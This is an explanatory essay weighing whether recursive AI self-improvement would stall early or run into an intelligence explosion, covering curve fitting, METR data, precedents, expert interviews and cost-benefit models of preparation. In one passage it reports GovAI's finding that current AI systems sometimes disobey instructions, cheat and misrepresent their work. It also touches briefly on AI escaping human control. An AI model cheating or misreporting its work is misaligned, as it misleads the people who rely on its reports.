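People can easily slip from arguing that a limit exists to arguing that it comes early. In *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the user hippke assumes that physics sets a minimum amount of energy needed for computing, that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it, and that algorithms can't improve forever. hippke concludes that exponential improvement would probably break down "before a singularity is reached".

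One commenter replied that these assumptions show only that improvement would break down at some point, and asked why that would happen before a singularity. The conclusion is trivial if "singularity" is meant strictly, but the commenter would use the word for a week of self-improvement that left human intelligence far behind, even if it stopped ten doublings past human level. The assumptions hippke makes don't rule out such a week.

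The post's case for a wall before an explosion depends on a made-up number. In hippke's illustration, an AGI with 200 points of intelligence runs on a kilowatt, and a few more points take ten times the power. If "a few" means five, a machine using a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, would reach only 230 points. If each tenfold increase added 100 points instead, the machine would reach 800. Intelligence rises more slowly than computing in both cases, so the assumptions don't favour either number. Hippke later made a weaker claim, that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than a human can exist. That is reasonable, but it doesn't make an early wall likely.

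The late-wall view has a similar gap. Another commenter pointed out that the brain of a 20-year-old with an IQ of 200 has used only about 3 megawatt-hours of energy, so physics must allow an equally intelligent machine to learn with the same amount. Hippke objected that this leaves out evolution, which produced the 700 megabytes of information in human DNA. The commenter answered that storing 700 megabytes could take as little as 6 trillionths of a joule. Evolution had probably used many exajoules (billions of billions of joules) to produce that information, but the commenter considered this irrelevant to what physics permits.

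Self-improvement is a search for better designs, so how far it would go depends partly on how much energy the search takes, even though that energy has no bearing on what physics permits. By the commenter's figures, evolution used over 10²⁹ times as much energy to find the design as storing it would take. AI researchers should search far more efficiently than evolution did, but nobody knows how much research a superintelligent design would take.

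Progress can also stop well short of what physics allows. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine and then stalled at about 3,500 km/h. Faster aircraft were possible, but there was too little economic or political will to develop them.

### Fitting a curve to its beginning

Another way to look for the wall is to extend the graph of past progress. The usual model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, an S-curve in which

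growth rate = g · (1 − x/K)

Here x is the current level, K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate with no ceiling. If K is 100, the ceiling slows growth by only 1% when x is 1, and by 10% when x is 10. The table shows what happens if x starts at 1 and would double every year with no ceiling.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
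| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After three years, the three cases differ by less than 7%. Forecasters also don't know g, which makes the problem harder. An exponential with no ceiling that doubled every 12.4 months instead of every 12 would stay within 2% of the last column for all three years. If each measurement could be wrong by 10%, nobody could tell the two apart.

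Measurements of AI are much less precise than that. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because different models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help much. Cook found in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* that a fit using only points before the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, can fail completely or have very wide margins of error. A few points spread along the whole curve are more useful than many at one end.

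Modis (2007) reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that if the data cover about half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence. But in the example above, x takes more than six and a half years to reach 50, and by then the ceiling of 100 is only one doubling away. The forecaster also has to know already that the curve is logistic.

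Modis warns that fitted curves tend to flatten too early and too low, especially when the data are noisy. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, includes the same warning and recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling.

This bias may explain the result of *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. It put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean that AI was already more than halfway to its ceiling. The S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimize this error, whereas METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. They accept that the comparison isn't fair and that the data alone can't rule out either curve. According to Astral Codex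 Ten, the next model released was above their curve.

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four differently shaped curves, including one that levels off, fit the data equally well but give widely different forecasts. On the exponential curve, AI would reach a time horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. On one that grows faster than exponentially, it would get there between mid-2028 and early 2032.

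Ge and colleagues also offer a second model, which is harder to dismiss. They treat AI's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They estimate that the first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and in February 2026 they projected that the second would do so that June. The product of several such curves can look roughly exponential as long as a new one takes off whenever an old one flattens. Progress stops when there are no more breakthroughs to start new curves, and there is little sign of this in the graph beforehand. The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic doesn't look like the start of a plateau, but we can't infer from it how many breakthroughs remain.

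Astral Codex Ten argues that people tend to predict too early that a trend will slow. The United Nations kept expecting falling birth rates to level out, and energy forecasters kept expecting the growth of solar power to slow. But these are selected examples, and the 1960 projection of an infinite population by 2026 was wrong in the opposite direction, because population growth did slow.

Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it already has. If the present era of AI began in 2019, this gives another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But the answer depends on when the trend started. Counting from 2024, when reasoning models sped up progress, the chance that it ends within two years is 50%. Either way, the rule only estimates how long the trend will last, and we still wouldn't know how far above human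 level AI would be when it ended.

### What "twice as intelligent" would mean

Better data would help only if researchers knew what to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that claims such as "improving exponentially" and "hitting the wall" need a scale with equal steps, like degrees Celsius, and that no such scale exists for AI.

IQ can't show where the wall is because IQ scores only rank people against other people. In the LessWrong discussion, hippke suggested that intelligence might level off at an IQ of 210. A score of 200 would already correspond to about one person in 76 billion, so there is nobody to compare a machine with at 210. And because the scores are rankings, there is no reason to call that machine twice as intelligent as someone who scores 105.

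Benchmarks can make the same progress look like either a wall or an explosion. Suppose an AI does long tasks one step at a time and a single mistake ruins the result. If it gets 99% of steps right, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, and at 99.75%, 277 steps. A graph of accuracy per step would show progress slowing, with gains of half a percentage point and then a quarter, while a graph of task length would show the length doubling each time. Neither graph would show how much better the AI had become at designing AI.

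METR's time horizon has a more practical version of this problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere it rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

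Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and when they plotted the models' underlying ability instead, the graph was almost identical to METR's. But METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows how much harder tasks get for AI beyond that length. Ordinary progress would look like an explosion if month-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than week-long ones, and like a wall if they are far more difficult.

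One way to avoid the problem is to measure how much a better model speeds up research, because that determines whether the loop accelerates. Estimates of r are attempts to measure this, and some are above 1 while others are below. Even a good estimate wouldn't show how far above human ability the wall was, because that requires a scale that covers both people and much more capable machines.

### Choosing a precedent

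People on both sides also argue from precedents, and those precedents point in different directions.

| Precedent | What happened | Where it suggests the wall is | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | Chips gained about 33 million times as many transistors in 50 years | Late | More transistors may bring much smaller gains in intelligence |
| Human evolution | Intelligence kept rising without enormous brains | Late | Culture may explain much of the human advantage |
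| Science as a whole | Each researcher achieved less as research grew | Early | Discoveries didn't directly create more researchers |
| Airspeed | The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h | Early | AI companies may be willing to keep paying for progress |
| Go programs | Machines passed the best players and kept improving | Late | Go has fixed rules and gives a clear result after every game |

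Both sides use Moore's law, so the same precedent can support either view. Counting the rows doesn't settle the question either, since anyone could add more. A precedent is useful only if it resembles AI research in the ways that decide whether the loop accelerates, including how much each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, how quickly researchers get results, and whether funding continues. None of the five precedents closely matches AI research on all three.

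The page *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, opens its answer with "It isn't clear". It then argues from the history of AI that researchers would probably overcome any remaining obstacles, as they have before. Computers couldn't reliably recognize pictures until 2012, play Go at the highest level until 2016 or write convincing articles until 2020.

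This is some evidence against a permanent wall, but a list of solved problems leaves out the unsolved ones. It is also little evidence about speed. The chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and matching that in Go took another 19 years. Even one delay that long would make progress too slow to really count as an intelligence explosion, unless AI made the delay much shorter.

Go is the most instructive precedent because it supports a sceptical premise but not the usual sceptical conclusion. Thorstad lists it among the fields where exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in performance, yet Go programs didn't stay at human level for long. They were still weak in the years after Deep Blue's victory at chess, but AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero later went from random play to far beyond any human in three days.

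Both can be true because the time a program spends near human level depends on how widely human players differ as well as on how fast returns diminish. Suppose a program gains 100 rating points each time its computing power doubles, and the gap between a good professional and the world champion is 300 points. The program needs three doublings to cross that gap, which take three years if computing power doubles annually but three months if it doubles monthly. Diminishing returns don't cause any particular slowdown at the champion's level.

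Go shows that diminishing returns don't have to keep a machine near human level, but AI research may turn out differently, since AlphaGo Zero never had to design its successor. Research also draws on many different skills, so for years AI could be superhuman at running experiments while people still had to choose the goals.

Even in Go, the size of the machine's lead depends on how one measures it. The best programs win almost every even game against people, so they are out of reach by win rate, but a strong player who starts with a few extra stones can still beat them.

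### Would a wall near human level be a coincidence?

The strongest argument on either side is for a late wall. Humans are probably not at "the top of the hill", as one of hippke's critics put it, and if the wall could be anywhere, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be just above human level.

How remarkable the coincidence would be depends on how far away the wall could be. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 doublings above the best humans, and an explosion needs seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold improvement. The chance of an explosion is then 65%. It rises to about 83% if the range extends to 40 doublings, and falls to 30% if the range ends at 10. The coincidence argument gives no basis for choosing a range. It also depends on doublings being the right unit, which brings back the problem of scale.

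A more serious problem is that the argument works only against a ceiling. A self-improvement loop can also fade because r is below 1, and then it fades wherever it starts. It has to start roughly at human level, because that is when AI can take over the research from people. So if r is below 1, it won't be a coincidence that self-improvement runs down near human level.

The late-wall view has the better case on ceilings, since nobody has given a good reason to expect one just above human ability. But most informed sceptics now rely on diminishing returns, where the late-wall view doesn't have that advantage.

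### What would separate the two views

Some observations could still favour one view over the other, though few of them are available yet.

| Observation | Expected with an early wall | Expected with a late wall |
|---|---|---|
| Time per doubling of efficiency, once AI does nearly all the research | Gets longer | Gets shorter over many doublings |
| Progress at a company that stops adding chips | Fades even though AI does the research | Continues, and may speed up |
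| Skills in which models have passed the people they learned from | Further gains become rare | Gains continue at a similar pace or faster |
| New methods introduced after a slowdown | Bring small gains at great expense | Restart rapid progress |

The second row would be the cleanest test of a software intelligence explosion, but no leading company has a reason to run it, because each of them wants more chips. The third row is the easiest to study now, in fields such as mathematics where a computer can check work that no human has done before, but good results there might not carry over to research that takes judgement. A single slowdown would also be weak evidence of a wall, because the airspeed record paused between generations of engine before it finally stopped rising.

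The evidence for the two views would also arrive at different times. Sceptics could gradually become more confident if effort kept rising, several new methods disappointed and every measure slowed together, although another breakthrough might prove them wrong. Supporters of the late-wall view could point to faster and faster doublings, but these could also occur just before a wall. They could prove conclusively that the wall is far above human ability only once an AI had reached that level.

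## How do proponents and sceptics frame the question?

No measurement yet shows where AI self-improvement would hit a wall, so proponents and sceptics also argue about who bears the burden of proof, and often about what is being claimed. Good, by contrast, wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines.

### Who has to prove it?

Felten's 2018 post on the CITP blog disputes Good's use of the word "unquestionably". Felten admitted that "we can't know for sure" whether machine design has the same diminishing returns as computer chess, but he thought the possibility put the burden of proof on people who predict a singularity. He is right to object to Good's wording, because anyone who calls a conclusion unquestionable has to deal with a credible alternative. But his argument doesn't establish how likely the alternative is.

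Thorstad goes further and says that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By an extraordinary claim he means one that seems unlikely before we look at the evidence for it (a low prior probability). He doesn't think it is enough to show that runaway growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations favour it. Until someone makes a stronger case, he would give the hypothesis a low probability, and he thinks its falsity "should be uncontroversial".

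The principle is sound, but people who follow it can still disagree if they start from different priors. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. Someone who initially gave an explosion a 1% chance should raise that to about 9%, while someone who gave it 20% should raise that to about 71%.

Thorstad assigns a low prior mainly because hardly anything grows so fast for so long. This is a fair objection to hyperbolic growth, but a weaker one to steady exponential growth, which he also counts as extraordinary, because his own figures show that the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for fifty years.

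The prior also depends on how strong the claim is. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until machines exceed our intelligence by as much as we exceed that of mice. GovAI uses "intelligence explosion" to mean something weaker, years of AI progress in months or less, which could happen even if progress then stopped well short of that level. Evidence too weak to support the first claim might be enough to support the second.

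Proponents have their own burden-of-proof argument, which is that a halt near human level is also a specific prediction and needs a reason. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both argued along these lines. This is a good answer to Chollet, who called an explosion impossible. It doesn't answer Felten, who thought machines might well keep improving, but too slowly for an explosion.

It also works less well against sceptics who rely on diminishing returns. They don't need human level to be special, because a loop with an r below 1 fades wherever it starts. But they do need r to be below 1, and anyone confident that r is below 1, or above it, needs to argue for that rather than assume it as the default.

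How much evidence a conclusion needs depends partly on how it will be used. GovAI says there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion consistent with the existing evidence. By Thorstad's standard, that is far too little to justify believing one will happen. But GovAI is arguing that governments should prepare for the possibility, which can be reasonable without that belief, just as people reasonably buy smoke alarms without believing their house will burn down.

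### Infinity or loss of control?

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* (2014), George Dvorsky, a journalist who writes about the future, took the proponent's side and Ramez Naam took the sceptic's. In 2026, Naam calculated that the self-improvement loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself.

Naam used "singularity" in the strict sense and pointed out that being twice as smart as a human doesn't mean you can make yourself infinitely smart. Dvorsky replied that nobody was claiming it did. He meant that AI systems would fairly quickly reach a very high level of intelligence and be too fast and too widespread for people to predict or control.

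Other proponents use a similar standard to Dvorsky's for what counts as an intelligence explosion. Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone working in the field expects infinite growth. He thinks a curve that goes to infinity can still be a good model if it fits until AI is many orders of magnitude above its starting point. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* requires only that AI progress become "very fast".

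Felten made a related mistake. He had argued in an earlier post that growth can't become infinite, and he thought this ruled out all growth faster than exponential, so he considered only exponentials. But Ord's examples show that growth can be faster than exponential and stay finite, so Felten dismissed the most important case without discussing it.

Proponents can also define "singularity" so loosely that their claim is too easy to defend. Dvorsky thought that a mass of narrow expert systems could escape human control without any of them being generally intelligent. Naam answered that we already live with spam, malware and corporations, which he called semi-autonomous superhuman intelligences. If "singularity" means only loss of control, one could happen without any self-improvement, and the value of r would be irrelevant.

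| Source | What has to happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, in Dvorsky and Naam | Intelligence goes to infinity | Physics alone |
| Dvorsky, in Dvorsky and Naam | AI outruns human prediction and control | Reliable ways to control AI, however fast it improves |
| Thorstad | Growth accelerates until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people | Returns that run out earlier |
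| GovAI | Years of AI progress take months or less | A speed-up that stays small |

By the end of the debate, Dvorsky was ready to retire the word and Naam was delighted to see more specific terms. Without it, they disagreed much less. Both thought machines could become smarter than people, and Dvorsky said he was "still on the fence" about whether their intelligence would rise quickly. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how far away such machines were and whether firewalls and other defences could contain them.

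### Hitting a wall, and other forecasts

The word "wall" has also changed meaning. Vinge used "opaque wall" in 1993 to describe a limit on foresight, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used "wall" in March 2022 to describe a limit on deep learning. In "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an article in the magazine *Nautilus*, Marcus argued that larger neural networks still lacked real understanding and that the gains from size might already be shrinking. He wanted researchers to combine neural networks with the older approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols.

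This was wrong as a forecast of a stall. According to GovAI, the best AI systems could complete only AI research tasks lasting seconds in 2023, but can now complete ones that take human experts hours to days.

Marcus's complaints about reliability have held up better. GovAI reports that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Some of the progress since 2022 also came from training models on problems with checkable answers, not just from making them larger. This supports Marcus's case only a little, because such training is still deep learning.

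People began talking about a "wall" again in November 2024, this time meaning a limit on pretraining, after press reports that the newest models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied on X that "there is no wall". By September 2026 the word had become a joke. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, subtitled issue 473 of his newsletter *Import AI* "Is the wall AI is hitting in the room with us right now?"

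The failure of these forecasts is weak evidence against an early wall for self-improvement, because a technique can hit a wall while researchers find a way round it. It is better evidence that people are bad at judging whether they have reached a wall.

Proponents have made forecasts that can be checked too. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and about four years of his forecast window remain. But 25 years is a generous window, and "greater-than-human" is vague enough that people may still disagree in 2031 about whether he was right. Even a clear success wouldn't prove that an explosion follows, because the first machine smarter than its designers might be slow to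 improve on itself.

Neither Dvorsky nor Naam made a prediction that can be checked. Dvorsky said that it could take decades or centuries and that timelines didn't matter, while Naam said only that smarter-than-human AI was much further away than enthusiasts believed. GovAI is more specific, saying that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If AI still can't do this by then, that will count against the fast view. If it can, we will know that automation came quickly, but not yet whether the automated research keeps accelerating.

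### What researchers believe

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits. The questions included how AI would speed up AI research, whether the researcher expected an intelligence explosion or doubted parts of the idea, and how worrying the risks were.

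Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints. At least 11 must therefore have both doubted an explosion and considered automated research a serious risk, so sorting researchers into believers and sceptics would misdescribe them.

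Limits on compute came up in 11 interviews and limits on data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good research ideas, which they often expected to be harder for AI. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles lay ahead.

We can't tell from these numbers what AI researchers in general believe, and Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus. They invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions on several questions, and one author worked out the themes.

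The definition is also a problem here, because the paper describes an intelligence explosion in one place as exponential growth in AI capabilities and in another as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension". A researcher could easily expect the first and doubt the second.

Opinion may also have changed since. In October 2026, Hinton wrote on X that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to believe an intelligence explosion could happen soon, according to Dong Jing (董静) in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

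### Faith and denial

Participants in the interview study offered explanations for why the other side was wrong. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that in academia, failing to criticize looks like ignorance. Sceptics said that AI companies exaggerate because they have to impress investors. Company researchers themselves said that the people who leave universities to join them are often committed believers.

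The 2014 debate between Dvorsky and Naam included a cruder version of the same exchange. Dvorsky was responding to a magazine article that he said treated the singularity as a faith-based initiative inspired by science fiction. He complained that the word's bad reputation had made "Singularity-denialism" fashionable. Naam thought the word had a "quasi-religious" air because people offered the singularity as the answer to illness, poverty and climate change.

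Each charge probably fits some people. A promise of rescue by a higher intelligence does resemble a religious hope, and some academics may well dismiss the idea without having thought about it. But either view could be correct whatever motivates the people who hold it, so we can't use their motives to determine whether r is above 1. They do give us reason to be careful with claims we can't check, such as a company's account of its own progress.

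One former company researcher gave Field and colleagues a better explanation of the split. The researcher said people inside the companies had heard confident arguments that progress would stop, and had then watched those arguments fail. That experience is at least evidence about AI, but it comes from a period when people did most of the research and compute was growing fast, so it doesn't show what a loop run by AI would do.

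### The September 2026 paper

The most prominent statement of the proponents' case is the paper GovAI published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some work for companies that benefit when people expect rapid progress, but they also want governments to consider requiring those companies to report much more about their research.

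The famous names add authority to the case but little new data. Davidson and Eth, whose earlier work on r is central to the argument, are among the authors, so a reader who has already taken that work into account shouldn't count it again just because Hinton has endorsed it.

The paper is more cautious than its reception suggests. It answers the question in its title with "preliminary evidence suggests that it could". In the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) first reported that the authors say self-improving AI "will create" an intelligence explosion, and then, further down and more accurately, that they call one far from certain.

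GovAI's confidence varies a lot between the possible obstacles. It calls the evidence on compute mixed. It has only indirect evidence that tasks which are hard to automate needn't prevent an explosion, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. It is most confident about diminishing returns, where it relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. Their central values for r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1, one as far as 0.38. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area.

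The paper's most quoted figure, a year of progress in about five weeks, comes from a short calculation with these estimates. They average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so under full automation each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast.

A λ of 1.40 is very high. Any value above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, so each researcher would have to achieve more as others joined. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate of λ was 0.3, partly because researchers have to share chips, a constraint that GovAI leaves out of this calculation. With a λ of 0.3 and the same r, a tenfold speed-up would take about 40 doublings and six years. Software would have to become roughly a trillion times better by then, and it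 might well reach a ceiling first.

GovAI presents the five-week figure as what would happen if r stayed at its estimated level and no other bottleneck appeared. It also warns that economists have tested these growth models only against growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than growth in an explosion. In a note at the end of the paper, the 22 authors accept that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but add that nobody can be certain how much progress is possible before then.

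## What is the gamble in acting on either view?

Governments, companies and investors have to make decisions before anyone knows when AI self-improvement will hit a wall. Waiting for proof is also a decision, and it works out well only if no explosion happens in the meantime. A simple version of the gamble has four possible outcomes, because the wall may come before or after an explosion, and society may or may not prepare for one.

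| | Society prepares | Society doesn't prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Early wall, no explosion | Money goes on safeguards nobody needed, and useful AI may arrive later | Society saves the money and gets the benefits sooner |
| Late wall, explosion | The explosion does less damage than it would have | Years of change arrive within months, with no laws, trained officials or technical safeguards ready |

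People who rely on an early wall risk being unprepared for an intelligence explosion (bottom right), and people who rely on a late wall risk preparing for one that never happens (top left). Being unprepared is much worse and harder to undo, since a government can cancel a wasteful programme but can't go back and prepare. However, preparing unnecessarily might be far more likely, and it could also be expensive, because "preparing" can mean anything from hiring a few experts to halting AI development.

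### When preparing pays

Let p be the chance of an explosion, L the loss if it comes and society is unprepared, f the share of that loss that preparation would avert, and C the cost of preparing. Without preparation, the expected loss is p·L. With it, society pays C for certain and still expects to lose p·(1 − f)·L. Preparing is therefore better if

p·f·L > C, or equivalently p > C/(f·L)

Suppose an unprepared society would lose L = 100 in an explosion, and preparing would mean a certain loss of 1 but avert a fifth of L. A prepared society then loses 1 if there is no explosion and 81 if there is one, while an unprepared society loses 0 or 100. If the probability of an explosion, p, is 5%, both have an expected loss of 5, so preparing is better if p is higher.

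The answer depends only on f and the ratio of the cost to the loss, so the units don't matter. Changing f or that ratio makes a big difference to the answer.

| Loss if unprepared (L) | Share averted (f) | Cost (C) | Preparing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 25 | never |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5% |
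| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 50% |

Nobody can estimate p precisely, but people with different estimates can still support the same policy. Someone who puts p at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support the measure in the first row, though they will disagree about the one in the fourth.

A tenfold error in f matters as much as a tenfold error in p, though much of the public argument is about p. Nobody has tested a safeguard in an intelligence explosion, so f is largely guesswork. It could even be negative. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish actors can be expected to take bigger gambles than are good for humanity. A company that would have held back a dangerous system might release it once a new technique made it somewhat safer.

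Economists' estimates of the value of a life give a rough idea of how much preparation could be worth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values the life of a 40-year-old American at around $10 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an explosion, an unprepared explosion has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and preparation would remove a fifth of that danger. Preparation then lowers each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points. If every American's life is valued at $10 million, this is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $3 trillion for the United States. The risk figures are made up, but even a benefit a hundred times smaller would justify hiring many inspectors and funding a lot of safety research.

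*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the objection that most of the preparation could wait, because many of the problems will arise only after superintelligence exists. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably does what people want, can help solve them, and if it is catastrophically misaligned, solving them in advance won't have helped. On this argument, only alignment needs work now.

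This is a good reason to postpone some work, such as planning how to share out a much richer economy's income. It doesn't apply to decisions that people have to make before or while superintelligence arrives, such as who controls it and what companies must tell the government. An aligned system might help whoever controls it stay in control.

### Tiny chances of vast losses

The threshold falls as L grows, and L has no obvious upper limit. Someone who counts every future generation that extinction would prevent might set L at 10 billion instead of 100. With the same f and C, preparing would be worthwhile if the chance of an explosion were above one in two billion. Even if C were a million times larger, the threshold would be only 0.05%. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks someone out of his wallet by promising an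 astronomically large reward.

The case for moderate preparation doesn't depend on numbers like these. In the original example, the cost was 1% of the loss and the threshold was 5%. People who reject that case have to argue that p is below 5%, that the safeguards wouldn't work, or that they would cost too much. They can't just point out that someone could abuse the formula by making L enormous.

Tiny probabilities also make f much harder to estimate. We usually can't tell whether a given measure makes a one-in-a-billion disaster more or less likely. Multiplying a huge L by an f that might be negative doesn't give us a reason to do anything in particular.

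Vast benefits cause the same problem as vast losses. Jones shows that if well-being rises without limit as people get richer, infinite wealth is worth any risk of extinction short of certainty, a conclusion he finds unappealing. Unlimited stakes can therefore justify total restraint or total recklessness, depending on whether they are losses or benefits. This is a reason to use estimates of well-being that have an upper limit, as Jones goes on to do.

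### What delay would cost

Preparation has a much larger downside if it involves slowing AI down. Better AI might cure diseases and make people richer, so delaying it could also harm people.

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should use the AI. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

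How soon they reach that point depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Effect of getting richer | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each doubling adds the same amount of well-being | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | Well-being approaches an upper limit | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | The upper limit is lower | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

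In Jones's model, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if γ is 1. But if the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the cost would be 12% of consumption, and society should never start using the AI, whichever γ is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures. His result is useful mainly for showing how strongly the answer depends on numbers nobody knows.

He also considers a singularity in the strict sense, where consumption becomes infinite immediately but there is a one-off risk of extinction. Suppose γ is 2 and a year of life at today's standard of living has a value of 6. The upper limit is then 7, so even infinite consumption would make a year only a sixth better. If consumption would otherwise never grow, people should accept a risk of up to 1/7, or about 14%, to get it. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide roughly half of that gain anyway, once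 later benefits are discounted, so the highest acceptable risk is about 7%. If γ is 3, it is 2.6%.

The acceptable risk would be much higher if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 instead of 100. It would rise from 7% to 30% with a γ of 2, and from 2.6% to 27% with a γ of 3, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the way that extra consumption does. Jones adds that if AI doesn't lengthen lives, giving more weight to the future makes extinction harder to accept, because there is more to lose. If AI does lengthen lives, the same weight can make a risk of 90% acceptable, because so many future people would live longer.

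Safety research might make it better to wait until the risk is lower, but Jones's model leaves it out. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds it. Its original calculations contained a coding error, and the version corrected in August 2025 recommends a pause under some assumptions.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes longer lives the centre of the argument. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone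 immediately, developing it increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If it added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, x would have to be below 33%.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that the world should accept a 97% risk, because waiting might lower it. In his models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, but longer if the risk starts very high and safety research is slow. He often recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Researchers could learn most during that pause because they would have the actual system to study.

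Bostrom's models probably make short delays look worse than they are, at least for the population as a whole. They assume that people have 40 years of life left and a constant risk of death, so 2.5% die each year. If the risk from superintelligence is 20%, a year's delay then has to reduce it to about 18% to be worthwhile. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are young enough to have decades left. At that rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from 20% to just 19.4%.

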